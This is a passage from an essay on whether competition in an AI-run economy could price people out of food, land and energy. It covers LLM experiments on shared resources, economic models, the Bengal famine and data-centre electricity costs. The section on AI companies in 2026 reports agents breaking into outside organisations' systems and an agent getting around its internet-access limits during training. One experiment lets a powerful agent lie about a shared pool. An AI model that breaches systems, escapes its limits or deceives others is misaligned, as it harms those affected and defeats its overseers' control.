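Someone who puts these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent should give an evolutionary future at least a 21 per cent chance. To get that bound below 1 per cent, they would need to be about 80 per cent sure of each protection, even assuming the earlier ones had failed. The calculation gives only a lower bound because a world government or a coalition might exist and still not use its power. Assadi adds that choosing the future would also take a great deal of knowledge about the long-run effects of different policies, and he leaves open whether anybody could have it.

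Under the formula, competition decides the outcome whenever all three protections are missing. All three are arguably missing today, yet countries do many things that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi replies that the present may be unusual. Most people now live far above subsistence, so they can tolerate some inefficiency, and technology changes so fast that no single approach has time to displace all the others. Both conditions might end if growth reached its limits.

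His result is also about choice, not survival. An evolutionary future could be good, and people could be alive in it. Someone who accepts the 21 per cent figure would still need premises 4 and 5 to conclude that anyone dies.

Assadi shares Carlsmith's worry that central control could turn into tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a global totalitarian state might be far more stable than earlier dictatorships. Its subjects would have no foreign country to compare it with. Its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and a rule against all change is easy to follow. Hanson worries that a government without competitors may slowly decay, as old firms and legal systems do. Assadi therefore suggests that promoting agreements between countries may be more promising.

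### Experiments with a shared resource

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can restrain themselves when they share a resource they could use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim. In its fishing version, five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they all see the catches and discuss them. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

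The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the third month's fishing empties the lake.

Most of the 15 models failed in every run, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going to the end in 53 per cent of runs, counting similar versions about a pasture and a polluted river. When Piatti and colleagues prevented discussion among agents running on the four best models, overuse rose by 22 per cent. Adding a selfish newcomer reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53 to 33 per cent. Telling the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable share lengthened the average run by about four months, which suggests that many groups had failed through poor foresight rather than greed.

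Later models did better in the original game. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated parts of the experiment and added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. They found that large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the reminder, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to fish more carefully. But the researchers ran each version only three to five times. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than the other models in a harsher environment. The others tended to collapse early whether they started out selfish or altruistic.

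Agents that can't talk may still be able to coordinate, even though copies of one model tend to reason alike and may all reach for the same thing at once. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed discussion from GovSim and had each agent work out a fair division from the task and from a public role that told it apart from the others. The groups' total gain was 400, compared with 207 when each agent tried to predict what the others would do. Agents in *The Energy Society* (2026) spend energy on discussion, and more of them survived without it, although they clashed much more often by choosing the same jobs.

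A shared resource can be harder for AI agents to preserve when it is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents share a reserve of electricity that partly refilled each day. Each agent had to keep its own supply running, and the agents could not communicate. They were copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 10 or 20 per cent, all three drew the reserve down too far and had less electricity later.

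The agents could have avoided this by cutting some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they had valued each round 95 per cent as much as the one before. This is weak support for premise 3, because more patience would have been enough without a treaty or ruler.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make laws. Five agents shared a lake, and each needed 7 tons of fish a month to stay in the game. They could propose rules written as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. When fish were plentiful, groups with laws completed all 12 rounds with no agent starving in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups without laws. After correction for the number of comparisons, this difference could be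 due to chance.

In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 tons a month to agents who needed 35. Groups without laws never avoided starvation, and groups with laws avoided it in 2.5 per cent of runs. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, the figure was 15 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. It rose to 27.5 per cent when the agents had more time to reason, and also when the group started with a reserve.

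Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members, while all eleven that succeeded with more reasoning did so by removing some. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would expel a member. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A coalition can therefore save a resource by excluding somebody from it, which would not help people if they were the ones excluded.

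Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what happens when one agent has more power than the rest. Four agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round, up to a limit. In some games, one of them chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" could take only as much as anyone else, but a "king" could take everything left. In the last version, the king could also lie about how much was in the pool. Borah ran each game five times for each of 11 models. These are the numbers of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the models:

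| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high scores among equals are partly due to the rules. Taking one unit earned the taker 1 point, while leaving it earned all four agents 0.75 each, so the temptation to take was small. GovSim's agents, by contrast, gained only from what they caught. More importantly, having a king ended the competition but made the outcome depend on the character of the model in that position. GPT-4o took little until the final round, while GPT-4o-mini took nearly everything at once, although it had answered every question correctly in a separate test on sustainable shares of the pool.

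All these experiments are short games among a few agents. None of the models that Rehm, Borah or Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested was among the strongest available in autumn 2026. The failures show that AI agents often do not restrain themselves. But the results changed with the rules, the reserves and the time allowed for thinking, which suggests that the agents are capable of restraint.

### Restraint among AI companies in 2026

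AI companies faced a test of restraint in 2026, though it concerned the training and release of AI systems, not the use of land or energy. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This supports premise 3 because a company that had promised to stop alone decided it could not do so while others kept going, as Critch's control loop would predict.

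The summer's events are evidence to the contrary. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account, reports that the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

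OpenAI went further after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

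These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work without a treaty or a law. But each company was responding mainly to failures of its own systems, and its pause did not stop rivals from moving ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for wider restraint on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. A company can take that step on its own, but the other two need a coalition and remained proposals. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

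On 25 September the United States announced an agreement with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump promised in the same week never to "stifle" AI, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

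As reported, neither agreement limits how much computing power, energy or land anyone may use. But they suggest that a coalition able to set such a limit would currently need only a few members, because a few companies and two governments control much of the most advanced AI. The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that nobody is limiting total use, but not the stronger claim that nobody could. A limit on energy would still be harder to agree on than the treaty on CFCs. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, but AI companies have no substitute for energy.

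## How people could be priced out of food, land and energy

According to premise 4, if no coalition limits how much the competitors use, an AI-run economy would outbid people for what they need to live, or displace them from it. Outbidding doesn't require any crime, so people could starve because they couldn't pay for food even if courts enforced every contract and title deed.

### Comparative advantage

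Economists often reply with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if she gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does.

Suppose a woman can grow 6 kilograms of potatoes a day or sew 3 shirts, and a machine can grow 60 kilograms or sew 120 shirts. The machine is better at both, but to grow a kilogram of potatoes, she gives up half a shirt and the machine's owner gives up two. She therefore has the comparative advantage in potatoes. Working alone, she could have 4 kilograms and one shirt a day. If she only grows potatoes and swaps one kilogram for a shirt, she has 5 kilograms and one shirt. The owner gains too, because he now gives up one shirt per kilogram instead of two.

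People could therefore still find something to sell to machines that did everything better. When Pethokoukis (2022) raised this point in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek, who teaches at the University of Virginia, agreed that both sides can gain from such an exchange but said the theory doesn't predict that the terms will be good enough for people to live on. The woman needs about 3 kilograms of potatoes a day to stay alive, and Ricardo's argument would still hold if she could grow only 2.

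Cheap machines alone would not starve the woman. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs set the price. With millions of machines, some would grow potatoes, and a kilogram would cost a sixtieth of what it costs to run a machine for a day. If running a machine costs $60 a day, potatoes cost $1 a kilogram and she earns $6 a day. If that cost falls to $6, she earns only 60 cents a day, but potatoes cost 10 cents a kilogram, so her day's work still buys 6 kilograms.

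This calculation leaves out the field. Suppose she rents one for 1 kilogram of potatoes a day and keeps the other 5 she grows, but solar panels on the same field would earn the equivalent of 4 kilograms a day. If her rent rises to match, she keeps 2 kilograms and slowly starves, although she works as well as ever and still has a comparative advantage in potatoes. Ricardo's principle assumes she has the same field whether or not she trades, so it doesn't guarantee that she can keep it. If she owned the field, she could ignore what the panels would earn and eat what she grew.

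### A fixed supply of land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, makes a similar argument about a whole economy. He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and tools, and W is land or any other resource that investment can't increase. Machines that can do any job count as labour. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L.

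Suppose a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and machines make both labour and capital a thousand times larger. Output grows only about 500-fold, because the amount of land hasn't grown. The wage falls by about half, and the rent on a hectare rises about 500-fold. A day's wage then rents a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling A would restore the wage, but it would also double the rent, so a day's wage would still rent only a thousandth as much.

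The parts of the survival bundle that need the most land would therefore become unaffordable first, unless farmers learned to grow food on much less land. The formula may exaggerate the effect because it assumes landowners always receive a tenth of all income. If machines could easily do without land, rents would rise more slowly.

Korinek predicts a similar split in prices in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The relative prices of computers, robots and human labour may fall, while those of energy, food and housing rise. Households could then struggle to pay the rent even if they own more gadgets than ever.

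In an economy without machine workers, wages can't stay below what people need to survive indefinitely, because some workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. Barnett argues that machines would remove this limit, because the total number of workers, including machines, could keep growing while people starved. Wages could then fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work. If that were a tenth of the cost of keeping a person alive, wages could stay at a tenth of what a person needs.

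He doesn't expect this to happen straight away, because technology may at first improve fast enough to raise wages. But he thinks progress must eventually slow, since even 1 per cent growth in productivity a year would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These forecasts are about wages, not deaths. In *Life after work*, written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to live better on other income even as their wages collapse.

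### How quickly the survival bundle could become unaffordable

Suppose a household spends 5 per cent of its income on the survival bundle. The price of the bundle grows by 20 per cent a year and the household's income by 5 per cent, both compounding continuously. After t years, the bundle takes up this share of income:

0.05 × e^(0.15t)

The 0.15 is the difference between the two growth rates. The bundle costs the whole income when e^(0.15t) reaches 20, so t = ln(20)/0.15, or about 20 years.

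For much of that time the household might not see the danger. The bundle takes 11 per cent of its income after five years, 22 per cent after ten, 47 per cent after 15 and all of it after 20. A poorer household that already spends half its income on the bundle would reach that point in less than five years.

The result depends heavily on how fast income grows.

| Income growth per year | Years until the bundle takes all income |
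|---|---|
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 15% | 60 |
| 19% | 300 |
| 20% | Never |

If a household spends 5 per cent of its income on a bundle of food, land and energy, that share stays the same as long as its income rises as fast as the bundle's price. Its income could keep up if it owned some of the land or machines that were becoming more valuable.

A price rise of 20 per cent a year for two decades is extreme, because high prices normally attract new supply. High prices can't increase the supply of a fixed resource such as land, but land is only part of the cost of food or housing. Suppose land makes up a tenth of the cost of a bundle of these goods and rises by 20 per cent a year, while the rest rises in line with income. The bundle then becomes unaffordable after about 35 years instead of 20. A small ingredient in fixed supply can therefore make the whole bundle unaffordable if nobody finds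 a way to use less of it.

### When wages rise instead

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks further up the ranking. This raises wages at first, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which everything else depends on. Later it lowers wages, because too many people are left doing too few tasks. But investment tends to raise wages, because a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

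Wages can fall suddenly after a steep rise, so workers' pay would give them little warning. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

If machines never run out of harder tasks to learn, wages can grow for ever, provided that the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than the stock of capital grows. With the paper's parameter values, capital eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, and its formulas give these results:

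| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

If capital grows by 18 per cent a year, faster automation helps workers until the share of tasks done by humans is falling by 9 per cent a year, and hurts them beyond that. But capital has never grown that fast for long in any large economy. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, wages would grow fastest when the human share of tasks fell by 1.5 per cent a year, and would stop growing when it fell by 3 per cent a year.

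If the list of tasks is finite, machines eventually learn all of them and wages fall sharply, however much people save. With the paper's parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, so workers keep a little over a third of what they earned. A person who now earns $60,000 would then earn a little over $20,000, and would still be far from starving if food and rent cost what they do today.

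A fixed resource makes the outcome worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model, wages fall even if some tasks always remain for people, because the shortage holds back investment while automation continues. In their simulation with a tenth of income going to mineral owners, wages peak after about ten years. On the same parameter values, they eventually settle at 0.14 units. For the worker on $60,000, a fall from 1.4 to 0.14 would leave about $16 a day, which is more than many people live on now but would not be enough if food prices rose sharply.

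Korinek and Suh also find ways to keep wages up. Machines that speed up research can raise the earnings of every kind of worker and resource. Societies can slow automation down, but this sacrifices a growing amount of output. They can also reserve some work, such as that of priests and judges, for people. If there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after machines can do everything.

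Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages. In his model, a worker earns the value of the computing power that her work saves. The economy automates all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People can still do that work alongside machines, or do other work, such as hospitality, that nobody has chosen to automate. Their pay stops growing but doesn't collapse, and the average wage ends up higher than before AGI. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero only because the rest of the economy grows so large.

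A tiny share can be enough to live on if the total is large and the price of food stays reasonable. But Restrepo assumes that computing power, which he sometimes treats as a bundle of computing and energy, can grow without limit. He cites estimates that the world's computers can now do 10²¹ operations a second and might one day do 10⁵⁴. If land or energy runs short long before that, the economy behaves more like Barnett's, and the steady wage in Restrepo's model is no longer safe. The two economists therefore disagree more about when a fixed resource will limit growth than about machines.

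### People and machines as two populations

Wages are only part of what keeps people alive. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, looks at survival directly by treating people and machines as two populations. Both do work, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. As he puts it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same. His simplest version has one product and one fixed resource, T:

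Y = Tᵅ × (Aₕ × Lₕ + Aₘ × Lₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how much work each person and each machine does. A population stays the same size when each member absorbs exactly what it needs for its upkeep.

Suppose α is one half and T is 100. Each person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to live. Output is then 10 times the square root of the total work. Without machines, 100 people produce 100 units, which is just enough for all 100. A larger population would run short.

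Machines also need 1 unit each. The table shows how many people can live alongside them, depending on how much work each machine does.

| Machines | People, if a machine does 1.5 units of work | People, if a machine does 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 71 | 132 |
| 67 | 60 | 133 |
| 200 | None possible | 100 |
| 300 | None possible | 54 |
| 400 | None possible | 0 |

Each of the weaker machines reduces the number of people who can live, even though it does more work than a person for the same upkeep. Because the resource is fixed, an extra worker adds less than the average worker produces. In this example, a machine has to be more than twice as productive as a person to add more than it uses. The stronger machines increase the number of people who can live at first, and with 67 of them it is a third higher than with none. Each machine after that adds less than its own upkeep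 and reduces the number again, until 400 machines use everything.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, calls the set of all lasting combinations the absorption frontier. Which of these combinations occurs in a market depends largely on who owns the fixed resource. At the point on the frontier that is best for people, people own all of the resource and collect the rent, while machines receive only what they need to keep running. At the opposite end, machines own everything.

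Even at the best point, people can't live on their wages. In the example with 133 people, one more person's work adds 0.25 units, a quarter of what that person needs. The other three-quarters come from owning the land. If people lost the land, work alone would not feed them, even though the economy was producing twice as much as before machines. Korinek thinks machines could gain an advantage over people by being more patient or productive, by using superior intelligence to extract a larger share, or by force.

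He also shows that as machines become more productive, the number of people shrinks towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep ownership of everything, machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human goods, or machines need something that only human labour can provide. An economy that ran entirely in space could meet the second condition, but one that put solar panels on farmland would not. The third looks unlikely if machines can do all human work.

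Some people object that an economy needs human customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas imagines an island where the owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, 200 items in all, while their machines could produce 10,000. Nobody else can afford to buy, so the machines stand idle and the economy shrinks. Korinek calls the general claim a fallacy because machines can be customers for other machines. For example, a steelworks can sell steel to a robot factory and buy its robots.

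Both can be right. Owners who had all they wanted would have no reason to outbid anyone for land, so the other islanders' problem would be access to the sea rather than competition from a growing industry. But if even one owner keeps building machines for the sake of having more, that owner's share grows and land becomes scarce again.

### Machines that copy themselves

In Korinek's model, people are safest when they own everything, but Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy in which people own all the electricity and firms and still end up with nothing.

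Machines in this economy use a fixed supply of electricity to make either goods for people or more machines. Each machine's software contains a number, h, which sets how many copies of itself the machine makes before it uses its remaining capacity to produce goods for people. Each machine has to leave one replacement, so the best value of h is 1. Occasionally an error produces a machine with a higher h, and its copies inherit the error.

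If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price system can keep machines that copy themselves too much from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for these machines, so a firm that has one can't sell the copies and gives the machine little electricity.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, they all sell for the same price and get the same electricity. A machine with h = 1.01 then leaves 1 per cent more copies in every generation than a good one. If one machine in a million has the fault, the faulty type becomes as common as the good type in about 1,400 generations. Machines that copy even more can then overtake it, and the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines.

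Good but imperfect inspection doesn't change this outcome. Suppose an inspection estimates how many copies a machine has made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way and larger errors steadily rarer. A good machine never scores above 1.1, so buyers can safely scrap the copies of any machine that does. A machine with h = 1.05 gets caught one time in eight and loses more copies than it gains. But a machine with h = 1.01 gets caught only one time in 200, so it gains 1 per cent, loses half a per cent and spreads. An inspection ten times as accurate would stop that machine, but not one with h = 1.0001.

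Ely and Szentes prove that this happens unless accuracy is perfect, because as a fault becomes very small, the chance of catching it falls faster than the advantage it brings. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. Under that theorem, a competitive market that meets certain conditions reaches an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

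The proof covers where the economy ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. With the more accurate inspection, the type with h = 1.0001 would need about 14,000 generations to double relative to good machines, which gives people plenty of time to notice that they are getting fewer goods. The result also depends on errors near the limit being rarer than small ones. If they were equally common, an accurate inspection could catch even tiny faults often enough to stop them. Prices are the only defence in the model, since nobody recalls a faulty batch, rewrites the software or bans it.

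People in this economy also don't suffer from high prices. In the economy's final state, electricity is free because no machine can use it to make anything people want to buy. The model therefore fits a bidding war for land less well than it fits the second danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people have money but nobody sells what they need.

### The fall in horse numbers

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to what happened to horses after the tractor. American farms had about 8 million horses and mules in 1867 and nearly 27 million in 1918. The early industrial economy needed more of them, partly because goods had to be carted to and from railway stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left on farms.

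The history of horses fits the theory of wages well. Machines first raised the value of horses' work and then lowered it, as in Korinek and Suh's model. In 1950 horses could still pull a plough, and they still had a comparative advantage, in Ricardo's sense, in some work. But on most farms their work was worth less than the cost of their feed and care.

The decline of horses and mules fits the theory of land much less well. Around 1915, these animals ate the crops from roughly 90 million acres, about a quarter of US harvested cropland. Farmers replaced them with tractors, which freed the land for other crops. Competition for the land didn't displace the animals, and feed was often cheap in the 1920s and 1930s while horse numbers were falling. The example shows that work can become worth less than the worker's upkeep, but not that a growing machine economy drives up the price of food.

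The comparison also fails because horses owned nothing. Their owners decided how many to breed and when to send one to slaughter, and much of the decline in their numbers came from breeding fewer foals. People decide for themselves whether to have children, can own land and can vote for governments that feed them. The United States still has several million horses, mostly because some people like to ride them, race them or keep them for company. A person with no savings or valuable skills might survive in an AI-run economy for a similar reason, but she would depend on someone else wanting to keep her alive.

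### Famine without a collapse in the food supply

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve even when there is enough food, because they can no longer obtain it. A person's entitlement, in his terms, is the set of goods they can legally obtain by growing them, working for them, trading or receiving support. A fisherman's entitlement to rice, for example, depends on his catch and on how much rice a fish will buy. If the price of fish falls or the price of rice rises, he can go hungry even after a normal harvest.

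Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 2 and 3 million people. He calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had raised incomes in and around Calcutta, and traders and households held on to stocks because they feared a shortage. The price of rice more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, while the wages of farm labourers rose far less.

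This is close to the mechanism in premise 4. One part of the economy boomed and bid up the price of food, and people outside the boom could no longer afford it. The pattern of deaths also fits, since landless labourers, fishermen and transport workers suffered most. Sharecroppers paid in rice and peasants who owned land did much better, because their access to food didn't depend on its price. Many industrial workers in Calcutta were safe because their employers sold them subsidised rice. Most of this happened within the law, and Sen wrote that such deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance".

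Historians still disagree about the size of the rice crop. Some, including Mark Tauger, think plant disease ruined much more of it than the official estimates showed. If so, the Bengal famine had more to do with a real shortage, and is weaker evidence that people can starve amid plenty. But labourers and sharecroppers still fared differently, which shows that survival depended on command over food.

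Sen's other cases show that famine can occur without a large rise in food prices. During the 1973 famine in Wollo, Ethiopia, drought destroyed farmers' harvests, and with them the income they needed to buy food. Food prices in the province stayed fairly close to normal, and some food left for other regions because local people couldn't pay for it. A collapse in income can therefore kill on its own, and an AI-run economy could cause one by making people's work nearly worthless.

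An AI-run economy would be more dangerous than wartime Calcutta because the city's war workers could eat only so much rice, whereas an industry that keeps expanding has no such limit on the land and energy it can use. On the other hand, the Bengal famine developed within months, in a colony whose government was slow to send help and never formally declared a famine. A rise in land prices over 20 or 30 years would give people much longer to respond, but they would have to act before the farmland was built over. Relief in Bengal needed only to move existing rice to people who couldn't buy it, while a country that had covered its farmland with solar panels would first have to grow the food.

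## Competition between data centres and other users today

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services, already buy electricity, memory chips, water and land in the same markets as households. People own them and pay for what they produce, so they are not an AI-run economy. But they are growing fast, so they provide a test of whether one group of buyers raises prices for everyone else, as premise 4 requires, and by how much.

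The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little under 3 per cent. Both figures cover all kinds of computing, including email and video. The share is much higher where data centres cluster. In Ireland it was 22 per cent in 2024. In the United States it was about 4.4 per cent in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*, an article written by the power supplier Shipley Energy. Sending power across oceans is expensive, so data centres' effect on electricity prices depends on how much spare supply is nearby.

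### The capacity auction in PJM

PJM runs the grid and wholesale power market for 67 million people in the eastern United States, according to Power Magazine. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Besides electricity, PJM buys capacity, a promise to have a power station available, or to reduce consumption, when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and holds an auction, normally about three years ahead. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted seller the same price, roughly that of the last offer it needs.

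Under this rule, a small increase in demand can raise everyone's costs a lot. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts of capacity, and owners will supply that much for $30 per megawatt a day but want $300 per megawatt for any more. The region pays $3,000 a day. If a data centre adds 5 megawatts of demand, the price rises to $300 per megawatt for all 105. The data centre pays $1,500 a day, and the other customers now pay $30,000 a day for the same 100 megawatts.

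Something similar happened in PJM. The table combines prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total ($ billion) | Due to data centres ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 7.3 |
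| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 6.3 |

The monitor calculates what each auction would have cost without any data centres, existing or forecast, and subtracts that from the actual total. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the difference over the four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent of all capacity charges. The yearly amount fell even though the data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts rose from about 7,900 to 21,500 megawatts. This is at least partly because a price cap has applied since the 2026/27 auction. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) calculates that data centres would have had a larger effect without the cap.

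In the latest auction, data centres made up about 13 per cent of forecast peak demand but caused 38 per cent of the $16.4 billion cost. If they paid 13 per cent of the total themselves, their share would be about $2.1 billion and the extra cost to everyone else about $4.2 billion. These estimates are approximate because, as PJM points out, customers with their own power stations or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price, and some of the forecast data centres may never open.

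High prices have so far attracted little new supply. The latest auction brought in 525 megawatts of new or upgraded generation and fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. PJM says this means thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, but does not make them certain. When PJM simulated the auction without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion to $29.7 billion, but the auction secured only 77 more megawatts. The simulation reused owners' actual offers, and owners might have offered more capacity if they had expected a higher price. Still, with so little time to build, the supply of power stations was nearly fixed, much like the supply of land in Barnett's model.

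New Jersey's regulators say in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) that one reason for the slow response is that investors hesitate to build when they don't know how many data centres will appear or how PJM will change its rules. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* also mentions problems in global supply chains.

Such a shortage can ease, as it did in MISO, the neighbouring grid to the west. MISO's summer capacity price reached a record $666.50 per megawatt-day for 2025/26. The next year, suppliers offered 3.4 per cent more capacity, led by new solar farms, and the annualised price fell from over $210 to between $116 and $126.

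### What reached household bills

The wholesale cost of power in PJM, including energy, capacity and transmission, rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11 of the 2026 cost to data centres' effect on the capacity market, so that effect accounts for at most 29 per cent of the rise.

Most of the rest came from the price of energy itself, which averaged $155 in January and less than $50 from March to June. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) attributes the rise in energy prices mainly to congested power lines and more expensive fuel. Data centres may have added to both the congestion and the cost of fuel, but the $11.11 doesn't include those effects.

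At $11.11 per megawatt-hour, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $10 a month if its supplier passes on the whole cost, or around 6 per cent of a bill at the average US price. Some households saw much larger increases. In early 2025, New Jersey's regulator announced that typical bills would rise by 17 to 20 per cent that June, and attributed this mainly to the jump in PJM's capacity price.

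The cost to households can differ widely within one state. PJM plans a separate "backstop" purchase, with 15-year contracts, to fill its 6,831-megawatt gap. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the original plan could cost households served by Potomac Edison up to $10.63 a month and those served by BGE up to 39 cents, according to Phillips in the opinion newsletter *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. Both estimates assume that households would bear the entire cost, but PJM has since proposed dividing it differently.

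Across the country, the effect is smaller. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that existing data centres have raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average. Wholesale power makes up about half of a retail bill, so that would add roughly 1 to 3 per cent to what customers pay.

### Why new demand can also lower bills

By contrast, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the US states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. Much of the cost of electricity comes from poles, wires and substations, which a utility has to pay for however much power it sells, so higher sales spread that cost over more units of electricity.

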